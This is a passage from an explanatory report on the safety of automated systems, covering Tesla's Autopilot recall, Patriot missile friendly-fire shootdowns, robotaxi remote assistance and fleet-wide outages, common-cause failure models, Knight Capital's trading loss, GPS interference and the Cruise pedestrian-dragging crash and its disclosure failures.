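In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars it had built with Autopilot and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. It issued a software update meant to improve those controls and show drivers more clearly which functions were on. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

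That is almost 99 percent of the cars, but the figure covers only installation. In April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose to turn it on, and the driver could easily turn it off again. This is a poor way to protect overconfident drivers, who are probably the least likely to opt in. No public finding appears to have settled whether the recall worked.

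The regulator is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs constant supervision despite its name. In March 2026, it moved that investigation to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### The Benavides verdict

A court in Miami divided the blame for one such crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

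Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (quoted in Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

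Tesla appealed. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which supports the company. The Chamber objects to what it sees as a new legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The regulator compared Tesla with other manufacturers and found its checks on drivers weak by industry standards. This somewhat weakens the Chamber's objection, although the regulator made the comparison years after the crash.

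Jurors decide who must pay and, unlike accident investigators, don't have to isolate the technical cause. Still, this jury rejected the idea that a driver's negligence frees the designer of all responsibility.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers supervising a weapon may have even less time than drivers. The American Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, classifies them by how they fly, and can fire missiles at them with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen.

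On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

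- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general and did not reflect the actual threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.
- The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace to check the label against.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms.

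The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew members were paying attention and followed their rules of engagement, but they trusted a label that they had little means of checking.

Ten days later, another battery's system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how the commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The commander apparently did not realise that readying the launchers was the last human decision before a launch.

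The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Its operating methods were largely automatic and suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

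John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, was more cautious about that remedy. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are poor at monitoring automated weapons and that adding an operator who lacks deep expertise gives little protection. The Tornado case supports his argument, since an operator was already involved and accepted the system's classification.

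### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis have remote assistants instead of a supervisor at the wheel. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an odd road closure, it sends a request to whichever assistant is free and qualified for that kind of question. The car's software accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant moves on to a request from another car. The software keeps driving throughout and handles any emergency by itself.

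These assistants do not watch one car for hours, which avoids much of the vigilance problem. But Bainbridge's point about time applies fully to them, because each request concerns a street they have not been watching and they must answer within seconds.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. Working around the clock, that many assistants provide about 706,000 minutes of attention a week. The cars drove over four million miles a week, so there was at most one minute of attention for every 5.7 miles. If a request takes an assistant ten seconds (an invented figure), the cars could have received at most about one answer per mile. The real number may be far lower, but staffing figures alone can't show how much lower.

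Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026). The report comes from one critical senator's office, not a Senate committee, but it draws on the companies' own letters, which are public.

Some companies gave reasons for withholding the figures. May Mobility wrote that they are not standardised and could mislead. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers, so a raw count would exaggerate how much they depend on people. Both points are fair, but the senator had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would largely avoid Waymo's problem. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. The kind of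 help its cars need has therefore changed, but without a total, readers can't tell how much help they need.

The companies were more open about delay. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger, citing research in which 300 milliseconds made remote driving unsafe, but that research concerned people who steer from a distance. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers under 3 metres in 250 milliseconds and more than 30 while an assistant spends three seconds looking at the picture. When a car keeps moving, the assistant's thinking time is therefore probably a larger risk than the transmission delay.

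About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, a practice the senator's office criticises. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so hiring only in the United States would not have prevented that error. The error also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice.

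Tesla told the senator in its letter that its staff may go beyond giving advice and, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. In April 2026, California adopted licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

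### Helping the supervisor

Most remedies try to keep the supervisor attentive. A car can check for hands on the wheel, but this measures a by-product of attention, as did the log that operators filled in without reading it. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, though a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Either check also needs a consequence that the driver cannot dismiss, such as slowing the car to a stop.

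Alarms are essential for rare events, and Bainbridge recommended alarms on the alarms. But many lights flashing at once confuse people, and an alarm can sound only for what the system has detected. If a car's software misclassifies a crossing lorry as open road, no alarm will sound. Simulating failures to keep operators alert may also backfire. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system.

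Limits on working hours vary widely among companies that do similar work. May Mobility's remote staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). It also trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them take time off for it. The companies' letters give no error rates by hour of shift, so outsiders cannot tell whether 12 hours is too long.

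Practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice at work.

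Engineers can also look for problems between person and machine before they build anything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Analysts diagram how the person and the machine each observe, interpret, decide and act, mark every point where information passes between them, and ask how each exchange could fail. The paper's invented example is a program that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If its advice is too hard to understand in time, the controller may learn to ignore it, even when it is right, or may follow it without understanding it. Testing only whether the recommendations were correct would miss both outcomes. The method has the same limits as other hazard analysis, and a worked example cannot show that it prevents accidents.

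### Designs that need no rescue

Some failures happen too fast for a human supervisor to handle, however much help they get. Bainbridge's rule was that a person can handle a process that allows several minutes for thought, but a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

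Robotaxi companies design their cars to make a safe stop if they lose contact with remote staff, but stopping can still cause harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes how a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, which is one reason the 737 MAX's design relied so heavily on its pilots.

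### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

A "human in the loop", someone who approves the machine's actions or can override them, does not guarantee safety, though companies and officials often say it does. The rate of uncaught failures is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the person misses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car fails once every 100 miles and needs its driver to take over. The driver stays alert and misses only one failure in 1,000, so an uncaught failure happens once every 100,000 miles. A second car fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one failure in five, so an uncaught failure happens once every 50,000 miles. Although the second car is a hundred times more reliable, it and its driver together are half as safe as the first pair. To be equally safe, the second driver would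 have to catch nine failures out of ten.

If the car improves to one failure in a million miles, it is safer than both pairs even with the driver asleep. The dangerous range lies in between, where a machine is reliable enough that its supervisor stops paying attention but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. The Autopilot crashes are consistent with this, but a proper test would also need the number of times drivers intervened successfully, which nobody has published.

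These failures do not mean that engineers should remove people wherever they can. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that human variability, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is indispensable because people adapt when a plan does not fit the situation. A remote assistant who helps a parked car around an unusual road closure adapts well because the car can wait and the assistant has a question to answer instead of a screen to watch. By contrast, the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, with a misleading label and no second source of information.

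A safety case that relies on a supervisor should therefore include evidence of how often the supervisor intervenes successfully, as it would for any other safeguard. The evidence should come from ordinary operators late in a shift, facing failures they do not expect and all the alarms that would sound in a real failure, which Boeing left out of its simulator tests for the 737 MAX.

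## Single causes that affect many machines

The robotaxis in a fleet usually run the same software. If it classifies deep water as road, every car that reaches a flooded underpass is likely to drive in until someone closes the road or changes the program. Human drivers' errors are mostly independent, although fog or black ice can catch many drivers at once. If one driver mistakes the flooded underpass for wet road, the next may still notice the water and turn round. The cars in a fleet also share a mobile network, satellite positioning and a team of remote assistants, and losing any of these can affect the whole fleet at once.

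The timing of failures can matter more than their average number. Suppose 1,000 human-driven cars each break down at random for one hour in every 1,000. At any moment about one car is blocking a road, and the city copes. If 1,000 robotaxis instead all break down in the same hour, about once every six weeks, the average is the same but all 1,000 block the roads at once.

In engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several units, or of a unit and its backup, from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is what the units have in common that exposes them all to the root cause. In the underpass, the root cause is the classifier's error and the coupling factor is the shared software. A shared location, maintenance team or set of procedures can also couple units.

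### The beta-factor model

Engineers often protect a system by giving it two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Suppose each channel fails once in every 10,000 times the system has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in every 100 million times.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, corrects this figure for shared causes. Let q be the probability that one channel fails, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other channel. Then

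P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.0001 and β = 5 percent, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.000000009. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail about once in |
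|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million demands |
| 1 percent | 990,000 demands |
| 5 percent | 200,000 demands |
| 30 percent | 33,000 demands |
| 99.9 percent | 10,000 demands |

A third channel of the same kind would barely help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

Choosing β is difficult. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions about separation, diversity, training and similar matters. The answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the computers, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary.

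The problem can be much worse in software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) allowed β to be as high as 99.9 percent for control systems in nuclear plants, because identical programs contain identical defects. At that level, a second channel adds almost no protection. They had to rely on expert judgement because there is little field data on software failures of this kind.

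A software defect has no effect until a particular situation triggers it. Robotaxis with the same defect usually fail at different times, because they are on different streets and meet different situations. But an event such as a power cut can put them all in the same situation, and then they may well fail together.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it missed one server when updating its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

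Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. For a new trading scheme that opened on 1 August 2012, Knight's engineers wrote code to replace a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

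1. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked.
3. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could not tell that it had already filled them.
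4. While the market was open, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of over $10 million a minute. The trouble began as one firm's error, whereas many firms' programs took part in the flash crash of 2010. Knight's error still moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, while the firm accounted for over half of the trading in them.

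Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The sequence is established in operation, and it shows two of the signs of careless deployment: an unverified change and warnings that nobody acted on.

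### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped in the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

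A service that answers cars' requests for help can become overloaded very suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants, the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, each take 30 seconds (an invented figure) to answer a request. Together they can answer 140 a minute, so if 130 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a car that asks for help will wait more than four minutes. A company that plans its staffing around ordinary days is in effect assuming that its cars will need help independently of one another.

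The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet had only about 1,000 cars, so that figure must count stops. It also says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and some cars obstructed emergency crews.

Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars had lost their wireless connection, that their software had rejected the assistants' advice, or that the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account confirms that the assistants were overloaded but doesn't rule out the other explanations, and Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. The stoppages were observed in operation, but the explanation for them comes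 mainly from the company.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This presumably means asking for confirmation less often, which should shorten the queue but also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also trained its hotline staff further and created a system for prioritizing problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

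These changes deal mainly with power cuts. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network and cover the roads with debris. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), said regulators should now require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

Stopping is often the right response when one autonomous car cannot determine how to proceed, since on a three-lane road it leaves two lanes open. If three cars stop side by side, they block the road, and the cars behind them cannot reach the kerb even if their software directs them to park there. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also argues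 that a pause in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, should not count as a safe stop.

In a similar incident on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports no injuries but mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

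A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as they were programmed to do. The mass stop was observed in operation, but this explanation, though plausible, is unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes when the service partly resumed that summer, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

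China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the incident (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026) and resumed in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). A draft national standard would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation sensibly on its own. This is a better rule than "stop if in doubt", but a car needs enough charge to follow it. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026).

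### Jammed and false satellite signals

Ships, aircraft and drones often find their position from satellite signals such as GPS. These signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. A spoofer imitates them and makes the receiver calculate a false position. Jamming is usually obvious, but a crew may not notice spoofing. In either case, one transmitter can affect every receiver within range.

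GPS interference is common. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, and a separate group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 spoofing hot spots (RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026)). The law firm HFW describes intense interference in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war there.

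Who or what caused a particular event is often an inference:

- **The North Sea, 9 November 2026.** About 80 aircraft lost GPS within 20 minutes, according to HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an unsigned analysis that places the source at sea level, north of the Dutch island of Texel. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) infers that a Russian naval ship was responsible.
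- **Long Beach, California, 29 January 2026.** Interference affected seven ships approaching the port at the same time, as Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe.
- **The Red Sea, 10 May 2025.** The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah. Outside analysts inferred spoofing from its tracking data, but its owner has not confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. gCaptain adds that other ships in the region had reported interference the day before.

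These ships and aircraft had crews who could use other instruments or look out of the window, so we learn little from them about what a machine would do alone. A closer example is a 2018 drone display in Hong Kong, where 46 drones fell and the organisers blamed jamming.

Ordinary faults can have the same effects as interference. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship near Australia's Great Barrier Reef on which one of three GPS units began giving a wrong position, probably because of a faulty antenna. Every navigation display showed that position, and the ship came within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally pass at 1,500 metres. The pilot realised the danger when he saw that a warning light on the reef, which did not depend on GPS, was showing red. Having three receivers gave little protection because all the displays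 relied on the same one.

### Remote takeover of a fleet

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist who had agreed to the demonstration was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and from there reached the systems that control the car. They cut its power on a motorway and later disabled its brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the weakness, and the mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

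Tests have shown that one car can be taken over remotely, but the takeover of a whole fleet has only been argued to be possible. The size of the recall indicates how many vehicles might have shared the weakness, though controlling them all at once would be a much bigger task than controlling one.

There appears to be no public record of anyone maliciously taking over the driving of a whole fleet, but smaller attacks have affected multiple vehicles. In Austin in 2010, a former employee of a car dealer disabled more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns, using a system the dealer had installed to pressure people who missed payments. In Moscow in 2022, attackers caused a traffic jam by ordering dozens of taxis with human drivers to the same address. In September 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two ships bound for the United States because of cyberattacks, according to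 RNTF's *Two US-bound ships hacked* (2026).

In Austin and Moscow, the attackers misused ordinary commands and did not need to steer anything. An attacker who could only tell every robotaxi to stop might do as much damage as the failure in Wuhan. Companies should therefore protect the "stop" command as carefully as the steering.

### Limiting a shared failure

In a **staged release**, a company installs new software on a few machines first so that a defect harms only those. This works if the early machines encounter the situation that triggers the defect. Knight installed its software in stages but found no defect, because the orders that used the new code did not arrive until 1 August. Waymo released the software behind its school-bus fault on 20 August 2025, and the first incident it linked to the fault came a month later, so a trial of a week or two might have missed it. Other triggers,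 such as a power cut, may not occur for years. Engineers therefore have to create rare situations during each stage. Staging doesn't help when the shared cause is a jammer or a failed network.

**Rollback**, returning to the previous version, is usually the quickest repair, but it has to restore everything the old version depended on. At Knight, staff restored the old code while orders still used the flag with its new meaning, which spread the fault from one server to eight. A company should rehearse a rollback before an emergency.

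**Independent backups** are a direct way to reduce β. A ship can check GPS against radar, and an aircraft can use sensors that track its own movement. Software is harder to make independent. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which people had separately written 27 programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is complex and makes maintenance errors more likely.

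Aircraft makers also need to know how interference affects equipment already in service. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the symptoms and the aircraft's location when they occur.

Shutdown switches suit trading programs well, since a program that stops sending orders does relatively little harm. Knight had no procedure for halting its program. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to react but not for an automatic limit.

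An emergency switch for a robotaxi fleet should make the cars leave the traffic lanes and park, a few streets at a time, because making them all brake at once would repeat what happened in Wuhan. The cars need to be able to do this without a connection. The switch also adds a new way for the whole fleet to fail together, since one mistaken or malicious command can reach every car. Requiring two people to approve the command reduces that danger but delays the response in a real emergency.

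**Fleet-level hazard analysis** treats the cars, their remote assistants, the mobile network and the road space as one system. A company could follow the York guidance, which covers one system at a time, and still miss the hazard of a thousand cars waiting for 70 remote assistants. Using STPA, analysts could name a delayed ambulance as the loss and "wait for an answer" as the unsafe command. They might then require cars that have not reached a dark junction to turn off and park once the queue for assistance exceeds one minute.

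Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley have called for companies to work with local officials on emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. A company could test such a plan by cutting the connection to a hundred cars on a closed site, sending the assistants many simulated requests at once, and timing how long it takes to clear a lane for a fire engine.

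## Deployment decisions, incident disclosure and safety management

A technical weakness can harm the public only after people decide to put the machine into service or keep it there. Often someone at the company already knows about the weakness, as Uber's staff knew about their system's trouble with jaywalkers.

A company may know about a problem and still not act on it, and schedule pressure is one reason. Once a company has promised a launch date, every open problem could delay it, and an engineer who raises one may have to prove that the system is dangerous when others should be proving that it is safe. Tests can be too narrow because teams test only the situations they consider realistic. The person who sees a warning may also have no quick way to reach someone who can act on it.

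The fourth reason is the lack of a stated threshold. Suppose a company decides in advance not to launch if its car fails to stop for a test dummy more than once in 1,000 runs (an invented figure). Three failures in those runs would then rule out a launch. Without the rule, managers who want to launch can call the same three failures acceptable.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021. In August 2023, a week after Cruise won approval to expand its paid service, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to scale back.

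At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

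In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timeline from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane while the car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
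| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
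| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after a drag of about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Cruise later described the first impact as unavoidable, but Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A human driver who took one second to react would have travelled 8.2 metres before braking, and so would have hit her. But a careful driver might have slowed down several seconds earlier, when they saw a woman stranded in traffic one lane away. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide.

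The drag is much harder to excuse. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The car's lidar did not cover the area close to its bodywork, but a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software had registered a side impact, so it pulled the car over for what was supposed to be a safe stop out of traffic. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel spun against the woman's legs, and the software detected the slip and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

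Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Like the taxi in the flooded underpass, the car did what its makers had built it to do. Tests become narrow when developers dismiss scenarios as unrealistic. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical".

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Waiting half a minute would have inconvenienced other drivers very little, although remote assistants can also make mistakes, as one did in Austin. Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets had pushed Cruise towards a design that moved off quickly. His longer analysis, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that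 Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car. He thinks the company removed its drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, despite many incidents in which its cars had obstructed emergency crews. This is his judgement of the company's motives, and neither commissioned report examined Cruise's safety practices.

### What Cruise told the regulators

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company handled the aftermath. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

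People working for Cruise had evidence that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and a remote assistant had seen the car pulling over. But the incident team first rated the crash as minor, and no message about the dragging reached the company's crisis channel until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Staff abandoned the written plan for such emergencies, reportedly because it took too much manual work. Executives spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact and left out the Nissan.

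By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV in separate meetings. In each, an engineer played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole crash, but his internet connection kept failing. No official asked about the dragging, and no one from Cruise mentioned it, even though a Cruise lawyer had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. That afternoon, the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly and asked about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency.

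Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its two written crash reports, due within one day and ten days, left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company had assigned the reports to a paralegal with little supervision. Its press staff also told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and continued to do so for hours after senior leaders knew this was false.

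Engineers asked on 3 October whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it fixed the problem. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Cruise apparently had no rule that would have decided the question automatically. The cars therefore stayed on the road for three more weeks, running the same software as the car that had just dragged someone.

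### The findings and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Vogt resigned, and GM replaced most of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the drag would probably not have sent the video to NHTSA within hours. But some evidence suggested that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the drag, and nobody corrected the omission. The lawyers did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that both GM and Cruise were their clients,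 and that their report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

Three authorities imposed financial penalties on Cruise. California's Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. In September, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and at least two years of closer oversight. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. This admission fits poorly with the explanation that a bad internet connection was to blame, though it concerns the written reports and not the meetings.

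GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so NHTSA had little left to monitor under its extra oversight. It is established that the crash and the dragging of the pedestrian happened during the service's operation, but the executives' intent is still disputed.

### Causes outside the machine

A purely technical account of the Cruise crash would end with the misjudged side impact, without explaining why the car was driving without a supervisor or why the fleet kept running the next day. Two studies, both drawing on Uber's crash in Tempe, try to make such questions part of accident analysis.

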